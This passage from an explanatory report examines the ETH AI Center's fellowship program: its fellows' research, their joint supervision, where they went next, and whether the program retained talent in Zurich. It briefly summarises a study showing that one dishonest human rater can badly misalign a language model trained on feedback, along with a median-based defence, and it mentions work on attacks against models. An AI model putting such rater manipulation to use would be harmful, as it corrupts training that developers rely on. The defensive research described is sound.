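They also answered several objections. One is that slower progress is natural because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They accepted that this may be true of typical attacks but said that protection against the worst ones had barely improved. The paper's evidence consists of six case studies, which give stronger support to the claim that progress is hard to measure than to the title's claim that there is none.

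Javier Abad studies safety, privacy and trustworthy machine learning. He names only one supervisor, Fanny Yang, on his website. His papers with her include one on how to combine language models so that they don't reproduce copyrighted text. The organizers of a leading conference selected that paper for a talk in 2025. He has also worked on releasing data sets without exposing the people in them.

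Thomas Kleine Buening joined as a postdoctoral fellow in 2025. He lists two mentors, Krause at ETH and Giorgia Ramponi at the University of Zurich. He combines preference learning, which uses people's choices to infer what they want, with game theory, the mathematics of strategic behavior.

The combination matters because developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and some raters may exaggerate to get their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that with existing methods a single dishonest rater can badly misalign a model. Kleine Buening did this work at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, but it is close to his interests as a fellow.

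The researchers proved that with *k* raters, any method that gives nobody a reason to lie must perform *k* times worse than the best possible model. They proposed a compromise based on the median, the middle value. Suppose five people give an answer 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 points. If the last person gives 10 instead, the average rises from 5 to 5.4 but the median stays at 5. Their method removes most of the incentive to lie, and its results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow, provided the data cover enough of the relevant cases.

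### Did two supervisors help?

Malsot and De Santi told Rietz that the different cultures of their supervisors' research groups were difficult at first. De Santi said the groups spoke different "languages". After about a year and a half, Malsot felt that she had "the best of both worlds", and De Santi was now "very happy". The interviews appeared in the ETH Zurich Foundation's fundraising magazine, alongside a quotation from the donor who supported both fellows. The early difficulties are the more believable part of the interviews, since a fundraiser has little reason to invent them.

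Joint papers are a more independent sign of whether both supervisors took part in the research. For four doctoral fellows, the papers described above can be compared with their lists of supervisors:

| Fellow | Supervisors | Supervisors who were co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Mačina | Sachan, Kapur | Both |
| Li | Cotterell, Sachan | Cotterell |
| Rando | Tramèr, Sachan | Tramèr |
| De Santi | Krause, He, Jorner | Krause, He |

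Mačina's research is the strongest example of joint supervision. His website lists eight papers with ETH colleagues, and both supervisors co-wrote seven of them. The tutoring benchmark draws on Kapur's field to define good teaching, whereas a computer scientist working alone might have measured only whether the answers were right. The two machine learning professors worked together on De Santi's paper, but the chemist was not an author and the experiments involved no chemistry.

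This test is rough because a supervisor can give useful advice without becoming an author, and one paper is a small part of a doctorate. It also can't show what the fellows would have done with a single supervisor. That would require comparing them with similar ETH students outside the program, and even those students have had a second advisor since 2022.

Some fellows have worked together on papers, as the Center hoped when it planned to house them together. Hakimi worked with Mačina, and De Santi with Marin Vlastelica, who held a postdoctoral fellowship. Supervision seems more concentrated than the Center's faculty of over 120 professors would suggest. Sachan supervised three of the seven fellows whose supervisors are named here, and Krause supervised two.

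## Where fellows went and what this meant for Zurich

On 26 February 2025 Alizée Pace became the first doctoral fellow to graduate. The ETH AI Center announced on Bluesky the next day that she would join Google DeepMind in Zurich as a research scientist. Daniil Dmitriev graduated second, on 16 May, and left Switzerland for a postdoctoral position at the University of Pennsylvania.

Few other doctoral fellows had had time to finish by then. Postdoctoral fellowships are shorter, which helps explain why postdoctoral fellows make up four of the seven people in this table of known next jobs:

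| Fellow | Fellowship | Next employer | City | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alizée Pace | Doctoral | Google DeepMind | Zurich | February 2025 |
| Daniil Dmitriev | Doctoral | University of Pennsylvania | Philadelphia | May 2025 |
| Javier Rando | Doctoral | Anthropic | Unknown | 2025 or later |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Postdoctoral | ETH Zurich | Zurich | Undated |
| Alexander Marx | Postdoctoral | ETH Zurich, then TU Dortmund | Dortmund since June 2024 | 2024 or later |
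| Francis Engelmann | Postdoctoral | Stanford University | Stanford | 2025 or later |
| Amartya Sanyal | Postdoctoral | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, then University of Copenhagen | Tübingen, then Copenhagen | 2024 or later |

Three of the four postdoctoral fellows became professors. El-Assady went straight from her fellowship to an assistant professorship at ETH, according to ELLIIT, a Swedish research network. She has also joined the Center's core faculty (SNF Nostos' conference profile, *Menna El-Assady*). Marx was a fellow from 2021 to 2023 (TU Dortmund's *Alexander Marx*). He then worked briefly in another ETH department before becoming professor of causality in Dortmund. Sanyal is an assistant professor in Copenhagen, according to *Amartya Sanyal*, a profile by P1, a Danish AI research center.

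Engelmann took another postdoctoral position, at Stanford. Dmitriev works in the statistics department of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, which still listed him on its staff page *Daniil Dmitriev* in October 2026. Rando became a safety researcher at Anthropic before finishing the doctorate and does not say which city the job is in.

The table leaves out two people who worked at the Center as postdoctoral researchers but do not mention a fellowship. Giorgia Ramponi was there from 2021 to 2023 and is now an assistant professor at the University of Zurich. The other person's unsigned *Curriculum Vitae* lists about six months at the Center, followed by a job at Meta's AI laboratory in Zurich from spring 2025 and one at the AI start-up Project Prometheus from January 2026.

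Of the six fellows in the table whose city is known, two took their next long-term job in Zurich. If Ramponi and the writer of the CV were also fellows, the count would be four of eight.

### Careers that are hard to trace

The Center had 25 fellows in December 2021 and has recruited several times since, so most careers are missing from the table. It does not appear to publish a list of its former fellows and their next jobs, though other institutions do. For example, the University of Tübingen's *Alumni* page for its machine learning cluster lists former members' next posts, at other universities or at companies such as Nokia.

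Five of the seven went to universities or research institutes, but the share among all former fellows is probably lower. Most of what is known about the seven comes from their own websites or from the institutions that hired them. Academics who want to attract students have much more reason to keep a website up to date than people who left research, gave up the doctorate or work quietly at a start-up.

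Profiles also go out of date. Nikola Konstantinov received a postdoctoral fellowship in 2022, according to *Dr. Nikola Konstantinov*, a profile by INSAIT, an AI institute in Sofia. The profile still describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH, so it is unclear whether he stayed in Zurich, moved to Sofia or went elsewhere.

### Coming to Zurich

Universities and research networks often describe programs like these as a talent pipeline. ELLIS (2026), for example, credits its doctoral program with "attracting, training, and retaining AI talent in Europe". Applied to the Center's fellowships, this description combines three separate claims: that people came to Zurich, trained there, and stayed.

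There is good evidence that fellows came to Zurich from elsewhere, especially the postdoctoral fellows. Engelmann had finished a doctorate in Aachen, Marx in Saarbrücken, Sanyal in Oxford and Konstantinov at IST Austria. El-Assady had been a researcher in Konstanz. None of them seems to have worked at ETH before.

The doctoral fellows are a more mixed group. Javier Abad Martínez, who works on copyright and privacy, had studied in Valencia and Cambridge and was working for a company in London. Dmitriev and another early fellow, Alice Bizeul, were new to ETH but already in Switzerland, where they had earned master's degrees from EPFL, ETH's sister university in Lausanne.

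Afra Amini came from Tehran, after a bachelor's degree there and a year as a data scientist at a large Iranian technology company. Amini first got to know ETH through a three-month summer research fellowship, a much cheaper program than the AI Center's fellowships, and recalled having "great memories" of ETH from that time in the ETH Foundation's *A critical view of the engine room* (2021).

Rando was already in Zurich before the fellowship, which began in 2023 after a master's degree at ETH, according to Rando's CV from February 2024. Rando had also done a research project with Florian Tramèr, the future doctoral supervisor, and they had published a paper together in 2022. The fellowship may have persuaded Rando to stay, but it did not introduce the two.

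### Training

Postdoctoral fellows had completed most of their training before they arrived. The ETH Board's *How human and artificial intelligence can augment one another*, an article about El-Assady, describes her specialty, interactive visualization, as a skill she brought to the Center. Two or three years there may have given fellows new collaborators and a stronger record, but the Center probably deserves little credit for their expertise.

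The claim is easier to defend for doctoral fellows, who earned a degree and learned to teach and supervise. Dmitriev was a teaching assistant for two mathematics courses at ETH and supervised three master's theses, and two of those students later wrote papers with him. Bizeul helped the Center screen and interview postdoctoral candidates from 2021 to 2023, which is unusual for a doctoral student.

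Fellows also learned from one another. Dmitriev has written three papers with Sanyal, one of them for a 2026 conference, well after Sanyal had left Zurich. Bizeul wrote at least two with Marx. Their shared offices may have had little to do with these collaborations, since both pairs could have met through professors without any fellowship. Sanyal worked closely with Fanny Yang, one of Dmitriev's supervisors, and Bizeul's supervisor, Julia Vogt, co-authored the papers with Marx.

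Companies also provided some of the training that makes fellows attractive to AI employers. Abad spent most of 2025 in industry, first at Apple and then with the Google DeepMind team in Zurich that works on Gemma, a family of language models. Bizeul interned at Amazon for six months, and Rando interned at Meta in the summer of 2024.

### Staying

Fellows can now work in industry without leaving Zurich. Google DeepMind hired Pace there, and Meta had a team in the city working on reasoning and AI agents. Anthropic is also advertising a job, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, on a growing Zurich team that helps develop new language models and mainly works on their ability to handle images and other non-text material.

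These offices make fellows more likely to stay, but the same would be true of any AI researcher in the city. Fellows are only a small fraction of the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers associated with the Center. A company that opened a laboratory in Zurich to be near this larger group would very likely have done so without the fellowships.

The new offices also don't end the shortage of large Swiss technology companies that Alexander Ilic described in 2020, since Google, Meta and Anthropic are all American. Rando, the only known founder among the seven, co-founded EXPAI, a Spanish start-up that helped customers understand AI predictions, in 2020. That was three years before the fellowship, so it can't have resulted from the Center's encouragement to start companies.

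Universities also kept some fellows in the city. ETH itself hired El-Assady, and the University of Zurich hired Ramponi in February 2024, as it announced in *Prof. Dr. Giorgia Ramponi joins our Department of Informatics*.

### Other routes to the same professors

An applicant who wants to work with a Zurich AI professor does not need the Center's fellowship. Most doctoral students at ETH still apply directly to a professor, and at least two other programs offer joint supervision.

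One is the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems (CLS), which ETH runs with the Max Planck Society, a German research organization. *Funded Ph.D. Positions at the Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems* (CLS coordinator, 2025) sets out the terms. Each student has one supervisor at ETH and one in Germany, spends 12 months at the second location and receives an ETH doctorate. At least seven of the 20 Zurich professors listed in the call for 2026 have also supervised ETH AI Center fellows, including Andreas Krause, Yang and Mrinmaya Sachan. The CLS deadline was 5 November 2025, two days before the ETH AI Center's.

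The other is the ELLIS doctoral program, which operates across Europe.

| | ETH AI Center | CLS | ELLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Two, usually from different fields | One at ETH, one in Germany | Two in different European countries |
| Time at another institution | Optional | 12 months | At least 6 months |
| Doctoral applications | About 800 for 2025 (unofficial) | Unknown | 2,111 for 2025/26 |
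| Doctoral places | 5–8 for 2026 | Unknown | 121 admitted for 2025/26 |

ELLIS admitted about 6 percent of the people who completed an application. Bizeul and Jakub Mačina both put the acceptance rate for the Center's 2021 fellowships at under 4 percent. If all 17 of the first doctoral fellows came through that call, more than 425 people applied. ELLIS discloses more than the Center about whom it selects, reporting that 26 percent of its new students were women and 51 percent had a European nationality.

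The Center's and ELLIS's programs overlap as well as compete. Pace was also an ELLIS student, with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems as her second institution, according to ELLIS's *Alizée Pace*. Her second supervisor, Bernhard Schölkopf, works there and also supervised Bizeul. Konstantinov had been in the ELLIS program before he came to Zurich. Both ELLIS and the Center can claim Pace's job at Google DeepMind as a success, so adding up their results would count her twice.

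Only 4 percent of ELLIS's roughly 500 students are on its interdisciplinary track, although many more are interested in subjects such as health. A pairing of supervisors as unusual as Mačina's is probably easier to arrange at the Center than through ELLIS.

### Would it have happened without the fellowships?

Bizeul's case gives the best indication of what would have happened without the Center. In 2021 she also won a CLS fellowship, which she declined in favor of the Center's. Had she accepted it, she would probably still have earned an ETH doctorate, possibly with the same two supervisors and a year in Germany, so Zurich might have gained a similar researcher anyway.

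Other fellows also had good alternatives. Abad turned down a fellowship from the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" in 2021. People who can choose between several awards are likely to do well wherever they go, and the Center picks such people. Stricter selection therefore makes their later success weaker evidence of the program's effect.

A fairer test would compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, such as the candidates who attended the January 2025 symposium but got no offer. The Center already has the names of each year's candidates and could find out where they were working five years later, to see whether the fellows were more likely to have finished a doctorate, worked across fields or stayed in Zurich. The groups would be small, so the Center would have to combine several years' candidates.

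Until somebody does this, the fellowships' effect on Zurich is a matter of judgment. They probably brought in some people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, most likely postdoctoral researchers with no earlier connection to ETH. There are too few fellows to have had much effect on the city's overall supply of AI researchers.

### Gains and losses from moves to industry

Whether Pace's move to Google DeepMind was good for Zurich depends partly on what the fellowships are for. It was a success by the standard of Ilic and Krause, who wanted closer ties with industry, and Alessandro Curioni's remarks to the ETH Foundation support the same conclusion. A company gets a researcher who knows the local professors, and ETH gets a contact in a laboratory with far more computing power than a university can afford.

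When a fellow who might have become a professor joins a company, they no longer teach or supervise students, and may no longer be free to publish everything. Donors who gave money for open research could reasonably feel that they had paid to train a company's staff. But the loss looks small so far, since only two of the seven fellows went to companies, though the real share is probably higher.

People can also maintain ties to both industry and academia. After leaving for Meta, the writer of the unsigned CV remained a guest scientist at ETH and continued to supervise students there. Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, sponsored Ramponi during her time at the Center, yet she chose a university career. She is now an affiliated professor at the Center, where she mentors Thomas Kleine Buening.
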